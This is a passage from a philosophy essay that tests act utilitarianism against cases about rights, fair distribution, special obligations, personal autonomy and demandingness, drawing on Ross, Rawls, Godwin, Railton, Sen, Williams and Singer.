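Perhaps the cases differ morally because the surgeon uses her victim and the bystander doesn't. We can test this by imagining that the one person vanishes just beforehand. The surgeon's plan then fails, because she needs his organs, while the bystander still saves the five and nobody dies. But Thomson adds a piece of track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would hit them from the other side if the heavy workman's body didn't stop it. Now the bystander needs him too, and some people feel more uncomfortable about this version, but Thomson couldn't believe that a bit of extra track makes a major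 moral difference.

This doesn't save act utilitarianism, since one pair of cases with equal totals and different correct verdicts is enough to refute it. But anyone who wants to replace it with a principle about rights has to explain why the verdicts differ. Ross's duty not to harm others isn't enough, because it counts equally against killing the patient and killing the workman. A utilitarian can also reply that if nobody can find a difference between the cases that seems to matter, perhaps our reactions to them aren't a reliable guide.

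### What is left when the doctor is certain

Utilitarians often say that Transplant misstates what their theory implies. In *The Rights Objection*, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) argue that no real doctor could be confident enough that killing a patient would turn out for the best. If people learned of the killing, they would be afraid to see a doctor, and many could die of undiagnosed illnesses. Suppose that exposure would lead to 1,000 deaths. The operation saves four lives on balance, so a 0.4% chance of exposure is enough to cancel the expected benefit. A utilitarian who judges acts by their expected results can call the operation reckless even if it happens to do more good than harm.

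This is convincing as practical advice, and it applies to the sheriff as well. It is less convincing as an account of what is wrong with the operation, since it makes the danger to other patients the main problem and implies that the surgeon would be doing nothing wrong if she were better at keeping secrets.

Now suppose the surgeon knows that nobody will find out and that there will be no other bad effects. The argument from risk then no longer applies. MacAskill and colleagues give several further replies. In the most interesting one, we imagine all six people before they know which of them is healthy. Each has a five-in-six chance of living if the surgeon will operate and a one-in-six chance if she won't, so all six would want her to. On this view, when we protect the young man, we favour whoever happened to have good organs.

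This shows that operating isn't simply contempt for the individual, since the policy would have been in the young man's interest too before he knew his position. But he now knows his position and has refused. The fact that he would have agreed in other circumstances doesn't mean he has agreed, just as I don't owe you money on a bet you never offered me, even if I would have accepted it yesterday.

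Utilitarians also raise the stakes by supposing that the young man's body could supply organs for a million people. Forbidding the operation then seems fanatical, but anyone who allows it has to say where between five and a million the answer changes, and any exact number looks arbitrary. This is awkward for a defender of rights, but it doesn't show that saving five people justifies killing one. A constraint can be serious without being absolute, and Ross had no figure for how much good justifies breaking a promise either.

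Utilitarians must then either explain away our reaction as the effect of a rule against killing that is extremely useful in normal life but gives the wrong answer here, or accept that the surgeon should operate. Both responses concede that the theory implies what the critic said it does.

### Ten and ten, or nineteen and two

Neither of these cases is about how well off people are compared with one another. To consider that, we need a choice in which nobody has done anything wrong or has a prior claim to what is available. Suppose a government has to choose between two policies that affect only Ann and Ben. The numbers measure their lifetime well-being.

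| | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Policy 2 | 19 | 2 | 21 |

Act utilitarianism requires the second policy because its total is higher by one. Many people would prefer the first, since the second leaves Ben very badly off and Ann is already doing fairly well without it. To prefer the first, they need only give some weight to how the total is divided, without thinking that equality is all that matters or accepting maximin, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible.

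The standard utilitarian reply about money is that an extra pound adds more to a poor person's well-being than to a rich person's, so taking from the rich and giving to the poor usually raises the total. Economists call this effect diminishing marginal utility. For example, suppose Ann and Ben have £200 to share, and each person's well-being is the square root of their money. An even split gives a total of 10 + 10 = 20, while giving Ann £196 and Ben £4 gives only 14 + 2 = 16. Utilitarians therefore have a strong reason to favour fairly equal incomes.

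But the table's figures measure well-being, so they already include this effect. Under the same square-root rule, Ann needs £361 to reach 19 and Ben needs £4 to reach 2, so Policy 2 could produce these figures by growing the economy to £365 while leaving Ben behind. It could also produce them if Ann needed much less money than Ben to live equally well. Anyone who says that an extra unit of well-being is worth less to Ann because she already has plenty gives up the claim that a unit counts the same whoever has it. Ben's 2 also already includes any resentment he feels.

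Robert Nozick took this idea further in 1974 with the utility monster, a creature that gets far more well-being from everything than we do. An apple might give you one unit of pleasure and the monster a hundred, and its appetite never fades. Utilitarianism then seems to require us to give it all the apples, and eventually everything else, as long as it gains more than we lose.

A utilitarian can fairly object that we can't imagine such a life and are probably picturing a very greedy person. The example of Ann and Ben is harder to object to, because it needs only two ordinary people, one doing well and one badly. Even Smart, who dismissed the duty to keep promises as too artificial to be basic, admitted that a theory that added principles of justice and fair distribution to the utilitarian principle was harder to argue against.

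### The separateness of persons

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, revised from the 1971 edition) offers an explanation of why utilitarianism goes wrong about distribution. One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as we do when we go to the dentist. Rawls thought that utilitarianism extends this reasoning from one life to a whole society, and so fails to take seriously that people are separate from one another.

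Suppose that the 19 and 2 in the table were two decades in Ann's life, and that the alternative was 10 and 10. She might reasonably choose the good decade and the bad one, because she would live through both. But when the 2 is Ben's whole life, he isn't compensated for it, because the gain that makes the total one unit larger goes to someone else.

Utilitarians reply that they do recognise Ann and Ben as different people. They count each person's well-being separately before adding it up, and they think Ann's gain is large enough to justify Ben's loss, even though it doesn't compensate him. Besides, if we choose the first policy, Ann misses out on 9 units, and nobody compensates her. Whatever theory we use to choose between people, somebody will be left with an uncompensated loss.

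This reply seems right but incomplete. The fact that people are separate doesn't by itself settle how to divide anything between them. Rawls used the idea to support a special concern for the worst off, and Nozick used it to argue that the state may not take from some people to help others. But it does remove one argument for simply adding up people's welfare. If the argument for maximising the total was that this is rational for a single person, utilitarians need another reason to do it across different people.

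### Where the complaints diverge

In all three complaints, critics point to something that is lost when we add up well-being. *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* describes the theory as one on which "it does not matter on whom the cost may fall". Desert depends on what people have done, and two men can suffer equally when only one has committed a crime. Rights depend on how we bring about a result and whether the person affected has consented, and fair distribution depends on how much each person gets.

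Because of these differences, the complaints can conflict. If the only way to help a blind man were to take an eye by force from someone with two, a concern for equal shares would count in favour of taking it, even though doing so would violate the sighted man's right to his own body. A court that jails a man who is already poorer and unhappier than anyone he has robbed may give him what he deserves while making the distribution less equal. So a critic who wants to repair utilitarianism by adding a single principle of justice must decide which of these complaints it covers.

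Some of the repairs are also much easier than others. Someone who cares about distribution can still say that we should bring about the best outcome, and count an outcome as better when the worst off have more. Ross treated desert similarly, counting happiness in proportion to virtue as a good to promote. That would even give him a reason to prefer 10 and 10 if Ann and Ben are equally virtuous. Rights are harder to accommodate this way. Suppose we count every killing as a terrible outcome in itself, in addition to the death, and a murderer will kill five people unless the surgeon kills the young man. Under the revised theory, she should kill him, because one killing is better than five, and his original objection still applies.

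## Special obligations: promises, family and benefactors

The surgeon's healthy patient has a complaint against anyone who tries to take his organs, but other moral claims hold only against particular people. If you promised to drive me to the airport and don't turn up, I can complain about you, but not about everyone else who stayed at home. Philosophers call duties like yours special obligations. We have them to people we have made promises to, to our families and friends, and to those who have helped us. Utilitarians find them awkward, because your daughter's well-being counts for no more in the utilitarian total than that of a child you have never met.

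### Godwin's fire

William Godwin, an English political philosopher of the 1790s, accepted this and applied it to his own parents. He imagined a palace on fire with two people inside, of whom you can save only one. One is Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, who is about to write *Telemachus*, a book that Godwin thought had cured thousands of readers of some error or vice. In the first version, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin*, the other is a chambermaid who turns out to be your mother. In a later version, in *Principals of Society*, Godwin replaced her with a valet who might be your brother, father or benefactor.

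Godwin would always save Archbishop Fénelon over the valet, and he thought that even the valet should choose to die in Fénelon's place. He asked what "magic" in the pronoun "my" could justify deciding otherwise.

If the valet were a stranger, many people would agree that you may save the man whose survival will help thousands. Far fewer would agree if the valet were your father, though nothing else has changed. A pluralist denies Godwin's claim that it doesn't matter whether the valet is your father, but doesn't have to say that you must save him, since a book could in principle do enough good to outweigh almost anything.

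Godwin had an argument for that claim, which he applied to gratitude. If I favour my benefactor and you favour yours, he argued, we can't both be right, because my benefactor can't be both better and worse than yours. But this assumes that favouring someone means thinking them more deserving. If I owe my neighbour ten pounds, I should repay him before I give ten pounds to charity, and I can do so without thinking him better than the people the charity helps. You should repay your neighbour too, and we don't contradict each other. Ross wrote that a benefactor is "not only a man" with a claim on our help but also our benefactor, which gives him a further claim.

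Ross thought the general mistake of ideal utilitarianism was to treat only one relation between other people and me as morally significant, namely that they could benefit from my actions. He agreed that this relation matters. But someone may also be my creditor, my wife, my child or my friend, and he thought each of these relations creates a duty of its own. A theory that leaves them out misses what he called "the highly personal character of duty".

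In *Deontology*, David McNaughton and Piers Rawling explain the difference by asking whether morality gives everyone the same aim. Utilitarians think everyone should aim for things to go as well as possible. If some special obligations don't derive from anything else, our aims differ, since I should look after my family and you should look after yours. Philosophers call a reason of this kind agent-relative because it refers back to the person who has it.

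Godwin later listed "the unqualified condemnation of the private affections" among the errors of his book, in a note quoted in *William Godwin* (Thomas 2019).

### Why utilitarians look after their own children

Utilitarians can defend nearly all of ordinary family life. Sidgwick pointed out that most of us have the power and knowledge to do much good to only a few people, so it is good that our strongest impulses to help are limited to a few as well. A parent, for example, knows what her son is afraid of and which medicine makes him sick. Close relationships also keep people mentally well enough to help others.

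We also need to make sure that somebody is responsible. If ten lifeguards all watch the whole beach, each may assume that another has seen the swimmer in trouble, so it's better to give each of them a stretch. According to *The Special Obligations Objection*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin sees special obligations in the same way, as general duties that we have distributed among particular people. All children need care, and they get more of it when each has its own parents than when everyone meddles in every child's upbringing. Godwin had already allowed a version of this argument for providing for one's wife and children first, though only "in ordinary cases" and with great caution.

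An attractive implication of Goodin's account is that when a child is orphaned or abused by its parents, the assignment has failed and the general duty falls back on the rest of us. A less attractive implication is that if you are responsible for your daughter only because this arrangement works well, you should hand her over to any couple who would bring her up slightly better, after allowing for the distress of the move. The account also fits gratitude poorly, since nobody assigned me responsibility for the person who once lent me money.

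### John, Juan and one thought too many

*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) describes a husband, John, who looks after his wife, Anne, for the reasons just given. He is attentive and affectionate, and when a friend praises him for it, he explains that people should help each other when they are specially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. His explanation is true and kindly meant, but Anne might well feel hurt to hear it, because she would have hoped that he did these things at least partly for her sake.

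Bernard Williams, Smart's opponent in their 1973 book, imagined a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man thinks "she's my wife, and in situations like this it is permissible to save one's wife", Williams said, he has had one thought too many. *The Alienation Objection* describes how critics use the phrase against utilitarianism. They argue that if every motive has to be justified by the greater good, we end up estranged from the people we love.

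Railton replies with the example of a second husband, Juan. When a friend asks Juan why he does so much for his wife, he says that he loves Linda and that, after all they've been through, doing things for her is almost part of him. He mentions the wider good only when the friend asks about needier people. He then says that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, that those who try to save the world alone usually burn out, and that you can't always put family first. Railton calls Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Consequentialism is the family of views, including utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one with the best results. Juan is committed to living the life that does the most good, but he doesn't try to calculate what that is whenever he acts. Similarly, a tennis player who is obsessed with winning may win more once he learns to care about the game itself.

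This deals with much of Williams's objection, which is about what a person is thinking, because a criterion of rightness doesn't have to be part of anyone's thinking. The problem also isn't peculiar to utilitarians. Railton also describes Helen, who nursed her friend Lisa through a depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen talks about what Lisa deserved and what they had agreed to do for each other, and Lisa may find that just as chilling. Williams's objection applies equally to someone who visits a friend in hospital in order to discharge one of Ross's duties.

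Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, think the problem lies deeper than motives, in the conditions on which the relationship continues. Juan would change his life if he stopped thinking that it was morally defensible. Railton answers that nearly all commitments depend on something, and that "contingency is not expendability". That seems right about Juan as described. Linda could admire a husband who would rethink their marriage if it made him ignore some serious wrong. But "defensible" is a much weaker condition than "best". A consequentialist should in principle be ready to leave her if another life would do even slightly more good, and it's hard to see how Linda could be pleased about that, even if he never checks whether one would.

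### The feverish child

To test these replies, we need a case in which the verdicts differ. A father's ten-year-old daughter has a fever and wants him to stay with her this evening. A boy of the same age a few streets away is also ill, and his mother is stuck at work. Neither child is in danger. Staying with his daughter would do 100 units of good, and going to sit with the boy instead would do 101. These figures cover all the consequences, including the girl's hurt feelings, the father's guilt and any effect on how he or other parents behave in future.

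Act utilitarianism requires the father to leave his daughter and go to the boy. Most people would say he should stay, and many would think he had wronged her if he left. If both children were strangers to him, nobody would feel he had to choose the girl.

Goodin's account doesn't avoid the counterexample. It explains why it is good to assign parents the care of their own children, but the assignment is only a means to more care overall, and tonight the father would do more good by ignoring it. A utilitarian could tell him to follow the assignment anyway, but that replaces act utilitarianism with a different theory, as Rawls's defence of punishment did.

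Railton addresses the problem with the case of Juan and Linda, who live in different cities and meet every other week. One week she seems low, so he makes an extra trip. The fare would have paid for Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, which would have done more good even after counting Linda's unhappiness and Juan's guilt. Juan knows this and goes anyway. Railton concludes that Juan acts wrongly but may have the right character. To be someone who would donate the money instead, he would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might then become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his whole life.

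*The Special Obligations Objection* gives the same answer about a parent who can save either their own child or five others: saving the five is right, but a parent who saves their own child acts from a motive that we should want parents to have. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this blameless wrongdoing.

This is the best reply available to an act utilitarian, and it explains why we would be wary of a father who could walk out so easily. Railton suggests that when Juan's visit seems right to us, we may be reacting to the kind of man who would have stayed at home. But both examples help the utilitarian, because so much is at stake for the strangers. Plenty of people who reject utilitarianism would think that a village's water matters more than a weekend visit. With the feverish child, the difference is a single unit. Suppose the devoted father stops at the door and sincerely asks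 what he ought to do. The utilitarian has to answer that he should leave, and that staying would be wrong, though we would forgive him for it. This gets the case backwards, because if anyone has something to forgive, it is the daughter, and only if he goes.

We might try to repair utilitarianism by counting parental care as a good in itself. McNaughton and Rawling point out in *Deontology* that this gives everyone the common aim of promoting parental care, so I should neglect my own children whenever that would increase the total amount of parental care. A father would then have to leave his daughter if that would persuade two other fathers to stay with theirs. The same reasoning would require a surgeon to kill one person to prevent five killings.

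### Ross against Pickard-Cambridge

The cases so far have favoured the pluralist, but W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, an ideal utilitarian, showed in a set of essays in 1932 that cases can also favour the utilitarian. Ross's case of 1,000 and 1,001 units was meant to show that a promise has a weight of its own. Pickard-Cambridge answered with promises that seem to have no weight at all, and argued that his theory explained this better than Ross's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells these cases with modern details.

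Chuck promises Peter that he will replace a string on Peter's violin by four o'clock tomorrow. Before he does, Peter falls ill and will never be able to play again. Chuck no longer has to replace the string. Utilitarians say this is because a new string would do no good. Ross replied that we should use common sense in interpreting promises, and that both men took it for granted that the promise would lapse if Peter couldn't play. Utilitarians such as Pickard-Cambridge can answer that the men took this for granted because the string would be useless.

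Both theories give the right verdict in this case, so it favours neither. Whether the promise lapses seems to depend on Peter's purposes rather than on the general good. If Peter were well and a better violinist across the road needed the string slightly more, nobody would think the promise had lapsed.

In the next case, Richard takes pity on a rich miser who is pretending to be a pauper, and promises to pay him $100 in six months. Before the money is due, Richard reads in the newspapers that the man is a fraud. Richard now has no reason to pay. Ross's explanation was that the promise came out of a conversation in which both men had implicitly agreed to tell the truth, and the miser broke that agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Ross needs an agreement to tell the whole truth, which sellers, for instance, don't usually make. This objection seems too strong, because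 the miser pretended to have no money rather than just keeping quiet about it, and an agreement not to lie is enough to rule that out.

Ross does worse with the poor man who becomes rich, and here Pickard-Cambridge's objection succeeds. A poor man asks Anne to pay him $100 in six months, and she agrees. Three months later he wins the lottery. This time nobody has lied, yet it seems that Anne needn't pay, or at least has very little reason to. Ross first suggested that someone with "a very delicate sense of honour" might consider paying, because she had been careless in promising without conditions. He then suggested that she had really promised to pay a poor man, and that there was no longer a poor man to pay. But Anne didn't say that. If Ross can add an unspoken condition whenever a promise seems not to bind, no case could count against him. A utilitarian can simply say that $100 does a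 lottery winner hardly any good.

He also had a good argument about how strongly promises bind. A promise to visit a sick friend binds us more than a promise to go to the theatre, and an explicit or recent promise binds us more than a casual or old one. Ross accepted all this and explained it by the value of what we promise and by how vividly both parties expect the promise to be kept, which are the very things a utilitarian would count.

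The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Phillips's view that a promise strengthens a reason we already have to do someone good. Suppose it makes the reason half as strong again. If visiting the sick friend does 40 units of good and the theatre trip does 4, a promise adds 20 to the reason for the visit and 2 to the reason for the trip. It adds nothing in the case of the useless violin string and almost nothing in the case of the lottery winner. The pluralist can then accept Pickard-Cambridge's verdicts without inventing hidden conditions, and still say that a promise makes a difference that the total good doesn't capture.

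Ross's last reply to Pickard-Cambridge was a case about a secret trust. A dying man, A, leaves his property with B, who promises to give it to C. C knows nothing about it. Once A is dead, nobody will be disappointed and nobody's trust in promises will suffer, whatever B does. D could make better use of the property than C, so on Pickard-Cambridge's theory B should give it to D. Ross called this breach of trust "outrageous". Most people would agree, so the case favours Ross.

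This case does not give Ross a complete victory. He wrote that when we feel bound by a promise, we think keeping it will bring some satisfaction to the person we promised, but A is dead. He could instead require only that keeping the promise do someone some good, and here it would benefit C. But if A had asked only for burial beside his wife, and this did nobody any good, Ross would face the same problem as with the promise to have a friend cremated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that both theories have to revise common opinion somewhere, and that Ross's advantage may be very small.

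That is fair to Ross's own version of pluralism. But, as with the cremation promise, a pluralist who concedes the lottery winner case only has to change a detail of the theory, while the secret trust case threatens the ideal utilitarian's whole theory.

### How far partiality may go

People have also used special obligations as an excuse, saying "we look after our own" to justify ignoring famine abroad and keeping jobs for members of their own race. Even when everyone behaves decently, special obligations add to the already great advantage of a child with devoted, well-off parents by giving that child a stronger claim on the parents' help than a neglected child has.

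Parfit found a further problem for anyone who puts their own child first. You and I each have one child, and we can't communicate. Each of us can give either our own child a benefit of 1 or the other's child a benefit of 2. These are the results, with my child's benefit first.

| | You help your child | You help my child |
|---|---|---|
| I help my child | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| I help your child | 0, 2 + 1 = 3 | 2, 2 |

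Whatever you do, my child gets 1 more unit of benefit if I help my own child than if I help yours, and the same is true for you. But if we both do what we think we should and put our own child first, each child gets 1 unit, when each would have got 2 if we had helped each other's child.

The argument works best against people who care only about their own child. Pluralists also recognise a duty to help others, so they might count a benefit to their own child as worth one and a half times the same benefit to someone else's. If I can give my child a benefit of 1 or yours a benefit of 2, helping mine scores 1.5 and helping yours scores 2. If you face the same choice, we each help the other's child, and both children get 2. But if the larger benefit were only 1.2, we would each help our own child, and both children would get 1 instead of 1.2. A moderate preference for one's own child therefore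 makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it. Parfit suggested suspending the preference in such cases when we can expect enough others to do the same. *The Special Obligations Objection* calls this ad hoc for anyone who thinks partiality is basic, though a pluralist could reply that parents who care about their children have every reason to accept such an arrangement.

The same article challenges pluralists to say how many other children's lives would outweigh your duty to save your own child. Hardly anyone thinks that you should save your own child if a billion other children will die as a result. But if the answer changes somewhere between one and a billion, any exact point looks arbitrary. The surgeon case raises the same difficulty. We can be sure that one life is too few and a billion is more than enough without knowing exactly where the answer changes.

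It is harder to say which relationships count. Ross's list includes creditors, children and "fellow countryman to fellow countryman". The first two have a clear basis for obligation, since a creditor has lent us something and a child depends on its parents. Sharing a nationality with sixty million strangers is much less like either, and if it is enough, a racist will ask why sharing a skin colour isn't. A pluralist needs to identify something in the relationship, such as dependence, a promise or a service received, that would also matter to someone outside it. Fellow citizens may partly pass this test because they pay for one another's schools and hospitals, but people do not pass it merely by belonging to the same race.

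Even a relationship that passes the test doesn't justify every kind of favouritism. A father may read to his daughter even if other children would enjoy the story more, but he may not leave a boy to drown to avoid keeping her waiting.

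## Personal autonomy: consent, private choices and one's own projects

The father who leaves his feverish daughter seems to wrong her, but other bad decisions wrong nobody because they are the person's own to make. If you take up smoking at sixty, or spend your savings on a boat instead of giving them to famine relief, your friends may argue with you, but most people would say it was up to you. Philosophers discuss both the smoking and the boat as cases of autonomy, though they involve different ideas.

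The smoking case involves your authority over your own body and private life, which limits what other people may do to you, even for your own good. The boat case involves a different kind of autonomy, the freedom to pursue projects that aren't the best for the world, which limits what morality can demand of you. Act utilitarianism has trouble with both, but a theory could accept one without the other, so each needs its own cases.

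### A patient who refuses

Margaret has gangrene in her foot. Her doctors tell her that she will die within months without an amputation, and that with one she would have ten more good years. She understands this, she isn't depressed, and she refuses. The doctors could sedate her and operate anyway. Suppose they know that she would be furious for a year and then enjoy her life, and that nobody else would find out. Counting everything, including her anger, operating would produce 60 units of well-being and leaving her alone would produce 10.

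Act utilitarianism requires the doctors to operate on Margaret's foot despite her refusal, but most people think this would be wrong. If she had arrived unconscious and nobody knew her wishes, the doctors would be right to operate. Her foot and prognosis would be the same in both cases, so her refusal must explain the different verdict.

Transplant also involves a patient who refuses, but there the surgeon takes from one person to benefit others, whereas Margaret gets the benefit herself. Hers is the only life at stake, so Rawls's complaint that utilitarians treat separate people as if they were one doesn't apply.

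John Stuart Mill was a utilitarian and also the best-known opponent of paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859) he held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and wrote that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." He defended this principle by its effects on well-being, arguing that people usually know their own circumstances and feelings better than outsiders do, that outsiders who interfere tend to get it wrong, and that making choices develops a person's judgement.

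These are strong arguments against giving doctors a general power to overrule their patients. But the points about who knows best are about what is likely, and Margaret's doctors know that the operation will help. Mill allowed us to grab a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Margaret, however, has been warned and still refuses the operation.

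Mill had a better argument for her case, because he counted individuality as one of the elements of well-being. If living by your own decisions is part of a good life, Margaret loses something when she is overruled, even if she ends up happier. But as with the damage to trust in Ross's promise case, counting this loss only raises the benefit needed for overruling her to score higher. If she loses 30 units by being overruled, operating still scores 30 against 10. If she loses 55, operating scores lower, but a treatment with a somewhat larger benefit would again score higher than respecting her decision.

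Treating choice as a good to produce can even favour operating. Margaret would make thousands of decisions in ten more years of life, but only if the doctors overrule this one. Mill argued similarly that the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which people sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up all their future freedom. To explain why the doctors must leave Margaret alone, we need to say that her refusal binds them, not just that her choosing is valuable.

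This authority doesn't have to be absolute. Most people accept laws that make drivers wear seat belts partly for their own good. A pluralist can accept them too, since having to fasten a belt is a much smaller imposition than losing a foot.

### Two readers and one book

The economist Amartya Sen proved that private choice can conflict with the Pareto principle, which is much weaker than utilitarianism. It holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank the first higher. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) begins with private matters such as the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your front. A liberal thinks society should let you settle at least some such matters yourself.

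Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. There are three possible outcomes:

- a: Prude reads the book.
- b: Lewd reads the book.
- c: Nobody reads it.

In Econlib's account, Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and his second choice is to read it himself.

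| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | c | a | b |
| Lewd | a | b | c |

Now we can compare the outcomes in pairs.

1. The only difference between a and c is whether Prude reads the book. That is his own business and he prefers not to, so c beats a.
2. The only difference between b and c is whether Lewd reads it. He prefers to, so b beats c.
3. Both of them prefer a to b, so a beats b.

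So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Whichever outcome we choose, another one beats it.

Sen's theorem is that no rule for ranking outcomes can avoid this if it has to work whatever people prefer, follow every unanimous preference, and let at least two people each decide between at least one pair of outcomes. In the example, the two private choices have outcome c in common, but the proof doesn't depend on that. Suppose Prude decides between p and q, and Lewd between r and s. Let Prude's order be s, p, q, r and Lewd's be q, r, s, p. Prude's choice puts p above q and Lewd's puts r above s, while both of them prefer q to r and s to p. The cycle now runs p, q, r, s and back to p. (If both had the final say over the same pair, they would only have to disagree.)

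The argument uses only the order in which each man ranks the outcomes, so we could make Prude's disgust a thousand times stronger without changing any of the steps. Someone who rejects utilitarianism only because it adds up different people's well-being therefore still faces the conflict. According to the science site Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since extended the theorem to people who describe and understand the same events differently.

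Nozick replied that someone who exercises a right to choose settles one fact about the world, and society can then rank only the possibilities that remain. Prude's right to decide what he reads doesn't imply that the world is better when he gets his way. On this view, the first two steps don't show that any outcome is better than another, so there is no cycle.

I find that convincing as an account of rights, but it has a drawback. If each man does as he likes, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, although both would have preferred Prude to read it. They could make a deal, but if they don't, nobody may force them. Nozick protects private choice by giving up the idea that we should always bring about what everyone prefers.

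### George and Jim

Bernard Williams was more interested in what morality requires of the person making the decision. In his half of Smart and Williams, he described George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George is opposed to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably advance the research faster.

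Williams's other case is about Jim, a botanist who wanders into the square of a small South American town, where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If he accepts, the others will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The prisoners beg Jim to accept, and he has no chance of overpowering the soldiers.

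Utilitarianism implies that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams thought this was wrong about George but "probably right" about Jim. In Jim's case, he objected to how utilitarians reach the verdict and to their finding it obvious, so he didn't mean the case as a counterexample of the usual kind.

They reach it through what Williams called negative responsibility, the doctrine that I am just as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. Williams agreed that if Jim refuses, the families can truthfully tell him that he could have saved the victims. But Jim wouldn't have made Pedro shoot anyone. Pedro has his own intentions, and a theory that treats him as just another cause leaves them out.

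The doctrine has the odd result that George has more reason to work on chemical weapons the keener his rival is to do so. If the rival were as reluctant as George, most of that reason would disappear. Williams thought it absurd to expect a man to set aside a conviction on which he has built his life just because other people's projects have changed which act would have the best results. He called this demand an attack on the man's integrity, meaning the connection between what someone does and what they care about most deeply.

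Utilitarians can reply that their calculation already counts George's convictions, since betraying them would make him miserable. Williams answered that if taking the job is otherwise for the best, a utilitarian should regard George's guilt as irrational. To show the danger of counting irrational feelings, he imagined a society in which most people are so prejudiced that they can't bear the presence of a small, harmless racial minority. Removing the minority might maximise well-being if we count the majority's discomfort. But if we exclude that discomfort because it rests on views that are irrational by utilitarian standards, we must exclude George's guilt too.

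Williams discussed in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* why some critics suspect that people who refuse to do distasteful things care mainly about their own moral purity. He distinguished a man who acts out of love for Isolde from one who acts to preserve his image of himself as a great Tristan. Only the second is self-indulgent. A utilitarian may be self-indulgent too if he abandons someone who depends on him and admires himself for serving the general good. If Jim refuses because he can't bring himself to shoot an innocent man, he may be making a terrible mistake, but he isn't necessarily thinking about himself.

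The verdict about George is less secure than the one about Margaret. Williams said it was "not hard to see" that the utilitarian answer is wrong, but many people would hesitate, especially if slowing the research might save thousands of lives. Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, also found it unclear exactly what Williams was objecting to. If Williams meant that we should never have to give up our deepest projects, his objection applies to nearly every moral theory, because nearly all of them require this when things get bad enough.

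Scheffler suggested a narrower objection, that utilitarianism requires people to give their families, work and causes exactly as much time and energy as would be best overall, even though people don't come to care about these things in proportion to how much good this does for the world. Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, defends utilitarianism by stressing how much any project depends on the work of countless other people. This gives George good reason not to think of his career as his alone, but it doesn't show that he should pursue it only when doing so is best overall.

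### The drowning child

You are walking past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. You can wade in and save the child, but your clothes will get muddy. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) used this case to argue that well-off people have a duty to give far more to the poor than they do. Singer was writing about nine million refugees from East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million.

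Singer's principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He also gave a moderate version, which requires us to prevent something very bad only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Neither version mentions maximising happiness, and doing something wrong in itself counts as a sacrifice, so Singer could hope to persuade people who aren't utilitarians. He argued that the duty doesn't depend on distance or on how many other people could help. If several bystanders were watching the child drown and doing nothing, you would still have to wade in.

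Someone might object that £5 from everyone in a similar position would be enough, so nobody has to give more than £5. Singer pointed out that this would follow only if the others actually gave their £5. Since most of them won't, your sixth pound will still relieve suffering.

The moderate principle would change most people's lives considerably, but Singer thought the stronger one was correct. It requires us to keep giving until another gift would cause us or our dependants as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave us nearly as poor as the refugees. The pond example doesn't establish the stronger principle, because it involves a single rescue at a small cost. If there were another child in the pond every few minutes for the rest of your life, it would still be wrong to ignore them all, but many people would think you could sometimes stop and go home.

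Act utilitarianism is at least as strict. *The Demandingness Objection* gives the example of a restaurant meal. The money could buy several bed nets, each protecting two children from malaria for about two years, so on this view eating out seems wrong. Most people think giving up the meal would be generous but not required. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory. Act utilitarianism has no such category, because it counts anything less than the best as wrong.

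Singer took this as a criticism of our ordinary standards, not of his argument. In a society that admires a rich man for giving away 5% of his income, a proposal to give half will sound absurd. Defenders of utilitarianism also point out that we accept enormous demands in wartime, and that extreme poverty does as much harm as many wars.

Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, asks why we judge how demanding a moral theory is only by what the giver loses. In his example, Sally will die unless Joe gives her one of his kidneys, and Joe could live a decent but reduced life with the other. We call a theory too demanding if it requires Joe to give the kidney, but nobody calls a theory too demanding for Sally if it lets him refuse and she dies. Ordinary morality also forbids Sally to take the kidney by force, even to save her life, so morality does sometimes demand great sacrifices.

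Sobel concludes that the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove, namely that the costs a theory requires people to bear matter more than the costs it allows to fall on them. In a later article, *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, he says that critics need to explain which costs count as especially demanding. He seems right that the size of the cost can't be the whole explanation. But our judgement that Joe may refuse can still count against act utilitarianism, even if we have misdescribed the reason for it. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) asks what kind of demand we think must have a limit. If we object to being held responsible for so much, and not only to the cost of helping, the objection comes close to Williams's.

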